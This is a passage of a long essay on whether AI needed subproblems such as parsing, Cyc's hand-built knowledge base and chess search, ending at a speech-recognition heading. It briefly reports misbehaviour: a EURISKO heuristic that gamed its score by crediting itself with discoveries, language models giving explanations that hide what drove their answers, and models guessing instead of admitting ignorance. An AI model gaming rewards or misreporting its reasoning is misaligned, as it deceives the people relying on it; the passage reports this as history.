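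This result is strong evidence against the claim that good translation requires a separate parser. But the two systems differed in almost every way, so the comparison can't show whether a parser had helped the old system or would have helped the new one. Google also kept working on parsing. *SyntaxNet Models for the CoNLL 2017 Shared Task* (2017) describes the trained parsers that Google released for 64 treebanks in March 2017.

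### Syntax in statistical translation

The older, phrase-based system stored translations of short word sequences in a large table and searched for the best way to combine them. Researchers had hoped that syntax would correct several weaknesses of this design. Philipp Koehn, a translation researcher, listed the expected benefits in a 2006 tutorial, and lecture slides from the University of Washington reproduce his list. Syntax would help a system put words in the order the other language uses, as with German objects at the end of a sentence. It would also help with words such as prepositions, let the translation of a verb depend on a distant subject or object, and make the output more grammatical.

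Google had tested the first of these ideas. *Using a Dependency Parser to Improve SMT for Subject-Object-Verb Languages* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2009) covers statistical machine translation (SMT) from English into languages that put the verb last. One of its examples is a 15-word sentence that begins "English is used as the first or second language". To translate it into Korean, a phrase-based system has to jump 13 words to put the verb at the end. Such systems normally ruled out very long jumps because considering them took too much time.

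Xu and colleagues parsed the English sentence and rearranged it before translation. A bilingual speaker wrote the reordering rules after looking at textbook examples. Each rule gives weights to a verb and the words attached to it, and the program sorts them from highest weight to lowest. The subject gets 0, the direct object −1, and the verb and its auxiliaries −2, and the program reverses the order of that last group. "John can hit the ball" becomes "John the ball hit can", which the phrase-based system can translate into Korean almost piece by piece.

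BLEU scores rose significantly for Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Urdu and Turkish. The Korean system had learned from about 300 million words of English with Korean translations, so the parser wasn't only making up for a lack of data.

Saphra, Cho and colleagues (2023) recall in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that linguistic structure often improved machine translation in experiments on small datasets, and that Google then tried the promising methods at full scale. But they write that Google's statistical system still "remained a phrase-based lookup table" at the end of its life, and that the research had produced "no lasting inventions based on syntax or semantics".

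This brief retrospective judgment doesn't quite do justice to the work of Xu and colleagues. Their method put a parser in front of an unchanged phrase table, so a system could gain from syntax while still relying on table lookup. But "no lasting inventions" seems right. The parser made up for the phrase-based system's difficulty in moving words over long distances, which a neural decoder doesn't have because it can draw on any part of the source sentence at any step. However, the human ratings by Wu and colleagues covered only English paired with Spanish, French and Chinese, so they don't directly show how the first neural system did on the languages for which Xu and colleagues had used a parser.

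Syntax also helped some neural systems for a while. Glavaš and Vulić cite a 2017 translation system that fed dependency trees into a neural encoder, and a 2019 system by Kasai and colleagues that used detailed grammatical labels to improve semantic role labelling (finding who did what to whom). But semantic role labelling is itself an intermediate subproblem closely related to parsing, so a gain there doesn't establish a gain on a task that users care about.

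### Teaching a language model to parse first

Glavaš and Vulić looked for such gains with a method called intermediate training, using parsing as the intermediate task. Developers usually take a model trained on raw text and fine-tune it, or train it further, on examples of the end task. Intermediate training adds another task between those two stages. In 2018, Phang, Févry and Bowman found that BERT did better on several tasks if it was first trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Later studies found no intermediate task that helped in every case, but the method clearly could work.

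They started with BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model trained for longer on more text, and added a small parsing component to each. For a word with vector *x* and a possible head with vector *y*, the component computes the score *x*ᵀ*Wy* plus an adjustable constant, where *W* is a learned matrix, and picks the head with the highest score. They kept this component simple so that the language model itself would have to learn as much of the grammar as possible. After training on an English treebank, the models attached 91.9 percent (BERT) and 93.0 percent (RoBERTa) of words correctly, about as well as the leading parsers, so poor parsing could not explain any later lack of benefit.

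They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks. In the first, inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, it decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, and in the third, it answers common-sense questions about social situations. They also tested the inference models on HANS, a set of adversarial examples that defeat shortcuts such as counting shared words. For example, "The judge was praised by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge praised the lawyer", although nearly all the words match.

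The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Training on parsing changed all of the model's parameters in the "whole model" runs, but only small added modules in the "adapters" runs.

| Task | BERT, no practice | BERT, whole model | BERT, adapters | RoBERTa, no practice | RoBERTa, whole model | RoBERTa, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 84.1 | 84.4 | 84.1 | 88.4 | 87.7 | 87.9 |
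| HANS | 53.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| Paraphrase | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.7 | 94.9 | 94.7 |
| Social questions | 60.7 | 58.8 | 58.3 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 67.3 |

Training the models to parse made almost no difference to their performance on inference or paraphrase, and BERT got slightly worse at social questions. The only sizeable gain was BERT's 3.4 points on HANS, the test where answers depend most directly on grammar, but RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on it. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned the relevant grammar from its larger training text. That would explain why RoBERTa didn't improve, but not why it got worse, so part of both changes may be chance.

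The results were no better when the parsing training used adapters, which left the original model unchanged and its earlier knowledge intact. This suggests that the results weren't due to the models forgetting useful things while learning to parse.

They did find some gains when models had to work across languages. They trained a multilingual model to parse a language such as Turkish, fine-tuned it on an end task in English, and tested it on that task in Turkish. The parsing training raised multilingual BERT's score on a Turkish test of cause and effect, with two options per question, from 52.0 to 57.4 percent, and on the Chinese version from 61.2 to 65.4 percent.

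But the model had also seen more Turkish and Chinese text during parsing practice. Glavaš and Vulić ran a control in which the model filled in hidden words in the same treebank sentences without seeing the trees. This alone brought the cause-and-effect score to 56.4 in Turkish and 63.2 in Chinese. On a Chinese paraphrase test, parsing practice raised the score from 76.4 to 78.7, and the control raised it to 78.6. On the French version, parsing practice raised the score from 86.3 to 87.1, and the control raised it to 86.8. So most of the benefit came from the extra text, except on the Chinese cause-and-effect test, where the control produced a little under half of the gain. XLM-R, a multilingual model that had learned from more text in each language, showed smaller and less consistent gains from parsing practice, and often did worse.

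Glavaš and Vulić compared BERT's internal states before and after training, and found that training on treebank parsing changed the upper layers about as much as fine-tuning on inference did, but in a different way. They suspect that the structure in treebanks is largely not the kind that tasks like inference require.

Another way of supplying syntax might have done better than intermediate training, but the alternatives that Glavaš and Vulić review don't look promising. In one, researchers trained BERT to imitate a model that had learned from syntax trees. BERT got better at predicting linguistic structure but slightly worse on a general set of language tasks.

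### Trees in models trained only on text

These experiments tested whether more syntax would help, but the models may already have learned enough syntax from text. In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised a probe to test whether a model's word vectors encode whole parse trees. The probe multiplies each word's vector *h* by a matrix *B* and measures the squared distance between every pair of resulting vectors, ‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖². Training adjusts *B* to bring these distances as close as possible to the number of links between the same words in treebank trees.

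In the sensible tree for the sentence about Alice, "car" is two links from "drove", by way of "in", and four links from "street". In the absurd tree, the two distances are swapped. If the probe places "car" closer to "drove" than to "street", the model's vectors reflect the sensible reading. Since *B* is the same for every sentence, it can't contain the tree of a sentence it wasn't trained on, so that information has to come from the vectors. According to Glavaš and Vulić, BERT's vectors contain enough information to reconstruct dependency trees, except for the direction of the links and the names of the relations.

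A model may encode a sentence's syntax tree without using it. Glavaš and Vulić cite studies in which BERT gave much the same answers on end tasks after researchers scrambled the word order. Either BERT did not use the syntax it had encoded, or those tasks rarely depended on syntax.

Researchers can test whether a model uses grammatical information by changing its internal states and watching the output. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) describes a 2024 study of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà located components that make verbs agree with their subjects. When they shifted these components' activity on Spanish sentences in the direction of their activity on English ones, the model switched between singular and plural verbs. This shows that the model uses at least one piece of grammatical information.

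Such experiments are still in the minority. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models and found that only 19 percent of the studies included one. Of 147 studies with probes, 85 percent recovered syntactic information. Of 140 papers on the internal workings of models, 79 percent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The last two percentages are based on the papers' own conclusions, and researchers are less likely to publish null results, so the true percentages may be somewhat lower.

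The review also covers tests of behaviour, the most common of which is BLiMP. It consists of sentence pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself", and a model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Models scored 72 percent on average, while guessing would give 50 percent. That average includes some very small models, and the best model matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories.

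Models were good at agreement, with median scores above 85 percent. They did worse where grammar interacts with meaning, for example on quantifiers such as "every", with a median below 75 percent. Probes succeeded about equally often whether models handled the grammar well or badly. This is another reason not to treat a successful probe as proof that a model uses the grammar competently.

More than half of the review's results concern BERT and its close relatives, so it is a better guide to the models of about 2020 than to current ones. Also, 69 percent of the articles it covers deal only with English.

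Translation requires some grammatical ability, since a translator has to tell whether the dog bit or was bitten. Language models acquire that ability as a by-product of predicting text. Nobody has shown that they need anything as detailed as a Penn Treebank tree. The annotators' two trees for the boatload of warriors had the same meaning, so at least some treebank distinctions make no difference to any end task.

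### Where explicit parsing still helps

Parse trees can still help when a model has little text to learn from. In *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models*, Qian, Naseem and colleagues (2021) trained models on at most 46 million words and word pieces of news. The models had the same design as GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. One version learned to produce a tree along with the sentence. For a noun phrase, for example, it predicted an action that opens the phrase, then the words of the phrase, then an action that closes it.

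On a set of grammar tests, the model without trees scored 66.5 percent and the one with trees scored 72.3. A third model, which also used the unfinished tree to control part of its attention, scored 74.8. OpenAI's own GPT-2 small, which was trained on far more text and no trees, scored 80.8. Trees therefore gave roughly half the improvement that more text did, as one would expect of a temporary aid. The tests measured knowledge of grammar, so they don't show how much trees would have helped with an end task.

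Tziafas, Kogkalidis and colleagues (2021) report a similar benefit for Dutch in *Improving BERT Pretraining with Syntactic Supervision*. Their model learned to predict a detailed grammatical label for each word as well as the hidden words. It roughly matched two established Dutch models, although its training text was about a tenth of the usual size. It scored 87.0 on recognising names, while the established models scored 87.4 and 84.8. It's hard to say how much the labels contributed, because the researchers didn't train the same model on the same text without them. Most of the tests also involved tagging or parsing, where grammatical labels would help most.

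This approach would probably be hard to use for languages with few digital resources, where it seems most useful. Graichen and colleagues found that accuracy on grammatical tests rises by about 7 points with each step up a five-level scale of digital support. But both experiments depended on a good automatic parser to label the training text, and a language with little text is unlikely to have one. Someone would first have to build a treebank by hand. Glavaš and Vulić obtained much of the cross-language benefit from extra text alone, so collecting text might be a better use of the same effort.

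Another argument for parsers is that people can inspect how they work. In *We can still parse using syntactic rules*, Ghaly (2026) accepts that most advanced language applications seem to manage without explicit parsing, but objects that their grammatical decisions are hidden. Ghaly's parser uses 145 hand-written rules, so a user can see which rule produced each part of a tree. It attached 53.8 percent of words correctly, compared with 58.6 percent for spaCy, a widely used parser. Both figures are far below SyntaxNet's, in spaCy's case probably because it and the test data follow different conventions about which word is the head. Readable rules help someone check a tree, but they don't explain how a language model arrived at a translation, because the model didn't use them.

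The case for parsing is much simpler in linguistics, where the tree itself can be the end task, and Glavaš and Vulić call the value of explicit syntax there "self-evident". A linguist who studies subordinate clauses, for example, wants to find them in millions of words of text, and Marcus explained how to do so by searching the treebank for particular combinations of labels.

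## Hand-built knowledge bases and common sense

Bar-Hillel thought that good machine translation would require a universal encyclopedia that machines could use, and that nobody could write one. In 1984 Douglas Lenat gave up a professorship at Stanford to try. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), aimed to encode everyday knowledge by hand in a formal language. It went on for about forty years and was one of the longest and most expensive tests of a dependency claim in AI.

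### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat worked on mathematical discovery before he turned to common sense. His 1976 doctoral program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started with 115 concepts, mostly from set theory, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding interesting ideas. AM scored each task on its list by how promising it looked and always worked on the one with the highest score. One heuristic proposed a broader version of any concept that had very few examples. Another made a new concept out of two whose examples partly overlapped. Such heuristics led AM to the prime numbers, which Lenat had to recognise in the output and name, and to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

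Then AM slowed down. It went back to elementary arithmetic and eventually printed a warning that no task on its list had a priority above 200. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute the slowdown to AM's inability to discover new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. By Lenat's estimate, each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries. The two numbers cancel, so a program with 250 fixed heuristics would probably make about 250 discoveries and very few after that.

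*EURISKO* described a successor program of the same name that could revise its heuristics as well as its concepts. In 1981 it helped Lenat win a tournament of a space-battle game with a strange fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Lenat gave himself 60 percent of the credit. He checked the program each morning and deleted bad heuristics. One had earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable, an early case of reward gaming. EURISKO eventually stalled in the same way as its predecessor, because it exhausted its rules for inventing heuristics.

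Haase (1987) wrote in *Discovery Systems* that Lenat's AM had "seemed to bring the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but no line of automated mathematicians followed. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw analogies from an enormous stock of ordinary knowledge, which his programs lacked.

The evidence for this was thin. Lenat and Brown themselves gave another reason for AM's early success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a program for one mathematical function often yields another meaningful function, while the same kind of change to a heuristic usually yields nonsense. That difference could explain much of the stall without appealing to a lack of common sense. Other researchers couldn't test the two explanations against each other, because Lenat never released the code of either program.

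### The argument for knowledge first

The second motive for Cyc came from expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. They often did well within their subject but failed absurdly outside it. Lenat liked to tell of describing his rusty car to a program for skin diseases, which diagnosed measles. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) called this problem brittleness. Researchers had hoped to fix it with machine learning or natural language understanding, but Lenat and his colleagues thought both approaches had trouble growing beyond small demonstrations "for want of a substantial base of real world knowledge". People learn something new mostly by finding a similar thing they already know and noting the differences, so a program that knows almost nothing has little to compare new things with.

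Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, described a circle in which a program needs common sense to understand text but must understand text to learn common sense by reading. He thought the only way to break the circle was for people to write the first million or so pieces of knowledge by hand.

Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, gave the fullest version of the argument in a 1991 paper, *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They expected three stages. At first, people would enter everything, and the system's knowledge would grow slowly. Past a threshold, the system would understand enough to read ordinary text, with people helping at the hard places, and growth would speed up sharply. Once it had read everything available, it could learn more only by running its own experiments. They estimated that the necessary knowledge base would hold about a million concepts. One of the estimates behind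 this figure was 900,000, based on an encyclopedia of 30,000 articles with 30 concepts each.

The argument contains two claims. The first is that no system can learn much from text until people have given it a large body of knowledge. The second is that each addition makes the next one easier, until the system can take over. Lenat stated both far more clearly than most researchers state the reasons for their subproblems, and he gave dates.

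### How Cyc works

Cyc contains everyday facts that encyclopedias leave out. Lenat gives examples: nobody eats while asleep; you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table. The project's staff wrote such statements in CycL, a language based on formal logic. The following lines, in simplified CycL, record that Anna had lunch at noon and state the rule about eating.

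```
(isa Lunch1 EatingEvent)
(performedBy Lunch1 Anna)
(occursAt Lunch1 Noon)

(implies
  (and (isa ?e EatingEvent)
       (performedBy ?e ?p)
       (occursAt ?e ?t))
  (awakeAt ?p ?t))
```

Terms that begin with a question mark are variables. The lunch has its own name, Lunch1, so anyone can add facts about it later, such as where it took place, without changing the first three lines.

Suppose a user asks whether Anna was awake at noon, written `(awakeAt Anna Noon)`. The inference engine, the part of the program that draws conclusions, looks for a rule that could produce this statement. It finds the rule about eating and sets ?p to Anna and ?t to Noon. It then looks for an eating event that Anna performed at noon, finds Lunch1, and answers yes. It can also print the rule and the three facts as its reasons.

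If Lunch1 had been entered in the first line as a BusinessLunch, a person would hardly notice the difference. But the engine would find no eating event, and couldn't answer, unless somebody had also entered `(genls BusinessLunch EatingEvent)`, which means that every business lunch is an eating event. It couldn't tell whether Anna skipped lunch or an employee forgot to enter a line.

A missing rule can also produce a wrong answer. According to a 2001 magazine account, Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it. Cyc had a correct rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but nobody had thought to add a rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

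The rule that you can see a person's nose but not their heart fails in total darkness and during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and places each in one or more contexts with shared assumptions, such as that there is enough light and the people involved are healthy. A context for vampire stories can contradict the one for everyday life without invalidating either. When arguments conflict, the program compares those for and against. Lenat and his staff had first given each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but dozens of people were making up the numbers, and comparing them became unmanageable.

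The engine also had to be fast. A general method for logical proof is too slow when it has to search millions of assertions, so the staff wrote more than a thousand reasoners, each for one kind of problem. By 2010 they had switched the general method off, because the system ran faster without it.

Lenat and colleagues gave an example of how Cyc might help an expert system. A doctor enters the rule that if a patient answers yes to "Do you have *x*?", then the patient has *x*. The rule has obvious exceptions, which Cyc was to find using knowledge that isn't about medicine. It would look up "asking a question" and find that this is a kind of two-way communication that also involves remembering. Communication requires that the listener understand and that the speaker want to communicate, and remembering requires an accurate memory. Negating each requirement gives the exceptions: the patient may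 have misunderstood the question, lied, or remembered wrongly, and the doctor may have misheard or misremembered the answer.

Lenat and colleagues themselves pointed out that the list left out the case of a deaf patient who never heard the question. They added that more knowledge would keep producing exceptions, each less likely than the last. They did not think anyone could write a complete description of even this one event.

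### Forecasts and costs

Lenat's early estimate is usually given as 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, figures that come from a popular 1986 book. The project's first published plan, from 1985, was more modest. It estimated that one encyclopedia paragraph took about a day to encode, and it allowed about 150 person-years to cover 30,000 short articles by 1993. The forecasts changed as the work progressed.

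| Year | Work so far | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | One year | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 |
| 1990 | Five years | Project might conclude around 1995 |
| 1995 | 100 person-years; 1 million hand-written axioms | High hopes for learning and reading within ten years |
| 2001 | 1.5 million assertions | 100 million by 2007, with help from the public |
| 2016 | More than 15 million assertions | General knowledge essentially done; ready for customers |

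The 1990 forecast comes from Lenat and Guha's *CYC* (1990), and the 1995 forecast from Lenat. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat spoke of Cyc's "doneness" and said that most of what remained to add belonged to particular fields, such as finance. On *Yuxi on the Wired*, which carries the fullest critical history of the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of labour and $200 million. The labour total is about six times the 1986 estimate and thirteen times the 1985 plan.

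The number of rules is a poor measure of what Cyc contains, as Lenat argued. Cyc had about a thousand occupations in 1995. It used one assertion, that two occupations are independent unless one is a special case of the other, instead of nearly a million separate rules such as "surgeons are rarely masons". So Cyc didn't necessarily hold 120 times as much knowledge as the 1986 estimate had called for.

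A fairer test is whether the hand work ended. In 1991 Lenat expected it to end at about 10 million facts. Cyc passed that number long ago, but in 2023 people were still checking each new axiom by hand before adding it. Liu estimates that an assertion cost about five dollars until 2010 and about 70 cents after 2015, but suspects that many of the later ones came from business rules that customers had already written down. The progress claim was therefore partly right at best, and Cyc never reached the point where hand work could end, on which the whole plan depended.

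### Early critics, and a lack of tests

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, replied to Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*, published in the same 1991 journal issue as their paper. He objected that they had gone straight from a few broad hypotheses to a huge engineering plan, skipping the hard questions about what it is to represent something. He argued that a sentence's meaning depends on who uses it, where, and for what purpose, and that much of what people know shows up in how they act, not in sentences they could recite. He doubted that a store of explicit statements, however large, could amount to understanding.

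Cyc's contexts went some way towards meeting the first point. But staff then had to write down the circumstances as well as the facts, and the circumstances have no obvious end either. Smith's second point was partly about bodies and action, and systems trained only on text have since done better than it would suggest. Drew McDermott, who had worked on formal common sense himself, had made a narrower criticism in 1987. He argued that most everyday reasoning isn't deduction, so a programme of writing down axioms and deducing things from them will miss most of it. Lenat seems to have accepted a good deal of this, since Cyc weighs arguments and doesn't rely on strict proof.

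Neither critic had measurements, and Lenat's company, Cycorp, published hardly any. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to formal methods, wrote in 2015 that outsiders could not easily tell what Cyc had achieved. Nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it, or even many examples of its reasoning.

Cyc's best-documented application was at the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could look for candidates for medical studies with requests like "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". MIT Technology Review reported that the system was meant to give its chain of reasoning for each patient. Lenat later said that about 95 percent of the assertions it used to answer the clinic's questions had already been in Cyc. If so, the system did use Cyc's general knowledge. But no one published an ablation in which a system with only the medical rules answered the same questions,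 so how much the rest of Cyc added is unknown.

Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* quotes a more generous view from Ramanathan Guha, an early member of the project who later worked at Google. He credits Cyc with techniques for representing context and reasoning at large scale, which he says have since reached most people's lives. His claim is about spin-offs, so it can be true even if the project's main bet failed.

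### The Winograd schema challenge

In 1995 Lenat offered two sentences as proof that language understanding needed something like Cyc. The first was "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", and the second replaced "feared" with "advocated". Readers take "they" to mean the police in the first and the demonstrators in the second. Lenat wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions".

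His pair was a variation on one that the computer scientist Terry Winograd had published in 1972. In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as an alternative to the Turing test. In another of their examples, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Grammar doesn't help, and a system that always chooses the trophy gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The three researchers also tried to avoid items that a program could solve by counting which words occur together.

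The test remained hard for programs for some years. At a contest in 2016, the best program solved 58 percent of 60 pronoun problems, where guessing would have solved about 45 percent. The organisers required 90 percent for a prize.

In 2018 Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le of Google tried a simple method using language models. They replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and chose the version to which the model assigned the higher probability. For the trophy sentence, this amounts to comparing P("is too big" | "… because the trophy") with P("is too big" | "… because the suitcase"). The models had learned only to predict text and had been given no rule about sizes. Scores on the standard collection of 273 sentences rose quickly after that. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI responded in 2019 with WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems, filtered to remove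 those that a program could guess from word associations.

| Year | System | Original test (%) | WinoGrande (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Trinh and Le's models | 63.7 | – |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 70.7 | – |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained on WinoGrande | 90.1 | 79.1 |
| 2020 | GPT-3, no examples | 88.3 | 70.2 |
| 2023 | GPT-4, five examples | – | 87.5 |
| | People | about 92 | 94.0 |

Researchers disagreed about what these scores meant. Some items were easier than intended because common word associations gave away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired; people write about repairing roofs far more often than about repairing trees. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found such associations in 37 of the 273 sentences. Trinh and Le's models got about 84 percent of those right, but only about 61 percent of the others. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in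 2021 that a system should get credit only for solving both sentences of a pair, and scores fell when they applied this rule. Some answers might also have appeared in the models' training text. OpenAI found signs of overlap with GPT-3's training text for 45 percent of the original items, though the score on the remaining items was only about 3 percent lower.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) accepted that language models had beaten the test, but denied that they therefore had common sense. Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped create the test, wrote the paper with Marcus and others. Both claims seem right for the systems of that time. The giveaways explain some of the early gains, but not scores near 90 percent on items that mostly had none.

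Lenat had said that statistics could not handle a particular kind of sentence, but models that learned by predicting text came to handle it about as well as people do. No score for Cyc on the test of such sentences was ever published. Wolfram (2023) recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* that in 2019 Lenat was still suggesting that Cyc might solve the test together with Wolfram's own system.

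Wolfram agreed "wholeheartedly" with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, and nothing in the record contradicts that. The trophy-and-suitcase problem, for example, does require such knowledge. The mistake was believing that people first had to write it down in logic. Common sense, like word senses, emerged largely as a by-product in systems that started with no hand-written facts.

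### What explicit knowledge still offers

Lenat was still defending Cyc's approach in 2023, the year he died, when he and Marcus published *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. The paper lists sixteen abilities that a trustworthy system should have, including explaining its answers, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and weighing arguments on both sides. Lenat and Marcus argued that language models have many of these abilities only unreliably, whereas Cyc can show each step from its assertions to its conclusion. They wanted to combine the two, with Cyc checking a model's statements and the model helping to translate English into CycL, which had been a bottleneck for Cyc. Cyc was meant to make language understanding possible, but they granted that ChatGPT and Bard often understood English better than it did.

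Their point about explanations is a good one. When the engine concludes that Anna was awake, the rule and facts it prints are the ones it used. A language model can also generate reasons, but these are more text and may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A printed chain of rules is still only as good as the rules, and Cyc could presumably have printed a step-by-step justification for its error about the molten statue.

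Lenat and Marcus also worried about reliability. In the lunch example, a knowledge base with a missing line gives no answer, while a language model may make one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller models on short factual questions. Out of every 100 questions, o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong, and declined only one. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong, and declined 52. When they didn't give the right answer, the older model had guessed almost every time and the newer one a third of the time.

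At least some language models therefore lost a strength of plain knowledge bases, which seldom invent facts. But the newer model, also a language model, guessed far less and got almost as many questions right. This suggests that guessing depends a good deal on how developers train a model and what they reward, and isn't an unavoidable result of doing without hand-written rules. OpenAI's own explanation is that most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model that guesses scores higher. Even the newer model was wrong on about a quarter of the questions.

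Language models turned out to store facts in addition to common sense. In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues asked BERT to fill the gap in sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". On one large set of facts, its first choice was right 32 percent of the time, about as often as a system that had extracted the facts from text with some help. Such memory is weakest for rare facts. In 2022 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that one large model answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when its training text contained around ten documents relevant to the question, and more than 55 percent when it contained ten thousand.

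The usual remedy is retrieval. Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. In 2020, Patrick Lewis and colleagues tested this on real questions from Google users. Their model with retrieval answered 44.5 percent correctly, compared with 36.6 percent for a model with many times more parameters but no retrieval. Developers can correct the passages without retraining the model, and readers can check them, so retrieval recovers part of what Lenat wanted from explicit knowledge. But the passages are ordinary Wikipedia prose that nobody had to translate into logic.

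Formal statements are still used where the content is precise and errors have serious consequences, as in libraries of computer-checked proofs. They are also used in knowledge graphs, which record simple facts as links between named things, such as *Dante – place of birth – Florence*. Wikidata, the free graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, has well over 100 million entries. In October 2025, Wikimedia's German chapter opened a service that lets language models search them by meaning. These graphs are far larger and far simpler than Cyc. They mostly hold encyclopedic facts, so the language model has to supply common sense, such as the knowledge that people are awake when they eat.

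Some developers now have language models build the graphs. In GraphRAG, which Microsoft researchers published in 2024, a model reads a collection of documents, lists the people, places and events in them and the links between them, and summarizes each closely connected group. It then uses the summaries to answer questions about the whole collection, which are hard to answer from a few retrieved passages. Lenat had expected the knowledge base to come first and enable machines to learn to read.

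## Subproblems in games, speech, vision and driving

Researchers in fields other than language also had subproblems that they thought they had to solve first, though language might be a special case because people had already written billions of words that a model could learn from. Speech recognition went much the same way as translation, and Richard Sutton later cited it together with chess and vision in his essay "The Bitter Lesson". The other fields fit the pattern less neatly.

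### Chess

Researchers worked on chess because they expected that whatever let a machine play it well would also let it do much else, not because they wanted a chess program as a component of a larger system. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who built one of the first chess programs, wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years.

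Some chess researchers reasoned from how people play. A strong player considers only a few lines of play and somehow picks the right ones. No machine could examine every line, so a successful one would apparently need the same judgment about which lines deserve attention, and that judgment looked a lot like general intelligence. The researchers therefore gave their program goals, such as keeping the king safe and controlling the centre, and had it examine only moves that served one of them.

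Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on speed, examining more than 100 million positions a second. It tried its own moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. It then scored the final positions with a formula and worked backwards, assuming that each side would pick its best move. The formula drew on about 8,000 features of a position, which Deep Blue's engineers had designed with help from grandmasters.

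Such programs also use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program knows that one move keeps the game even, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a rook. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. With *b* moves available in each position, a full search to depth *d* covers about *b*^*d* positions. At best, pruning reduces this to about 2*b*^(*d*/2). For 35 moves and a depth of eight, this cuts the search from two trillion positions to three million. Newell and Simon were among several people who invented this method independently, so their work on chess did help later chess programs.

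The approach that worked for chess helped much less with anything else. Deep Blue could not play checkers or hold a conversation. John McCarthy pointed out that chess programs "rely on the limited effective branching of the chess move tree". Programs built the same way remained weak at Go, where a player often has more than 200 legal moves.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, came closer to what Newell, Shaw and Simon had imagined. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a forecast of the game's result. A search then repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

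Q + *c* · *p* · √N / (1 + *n*)

where Q is the average forecast after that move so far, *n* is how often the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves in the position, and *c* controls how much the search explores. The search tries moves that the network likes first, and drops them if they lead to bad positions. After each game, training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its forecasts closer to the actual result, so the next search starts with better advice.

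In a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional program, lost six and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million. AlphaZero had learned to be selective about which positions to examine. The same method mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi. But it needed exact rules, an unambiguous winner and millions of practice games, and few tasks outside games offer all three.

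The progress claim mostly failed, first for a machine that played by brute force and then for one that played with something like judgment. DeepMind did later adapt AlphaZero's method for AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof also started from a language model, and language models did not come from work on chess.

Look-ahead search, a subproblem within chess and Go, has a much better record. In DeepMind's tests, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor for Go, had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 when its network played alone. A 200-point gap on that scale means the stronger side should win about three games in four.

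### Speech recognition

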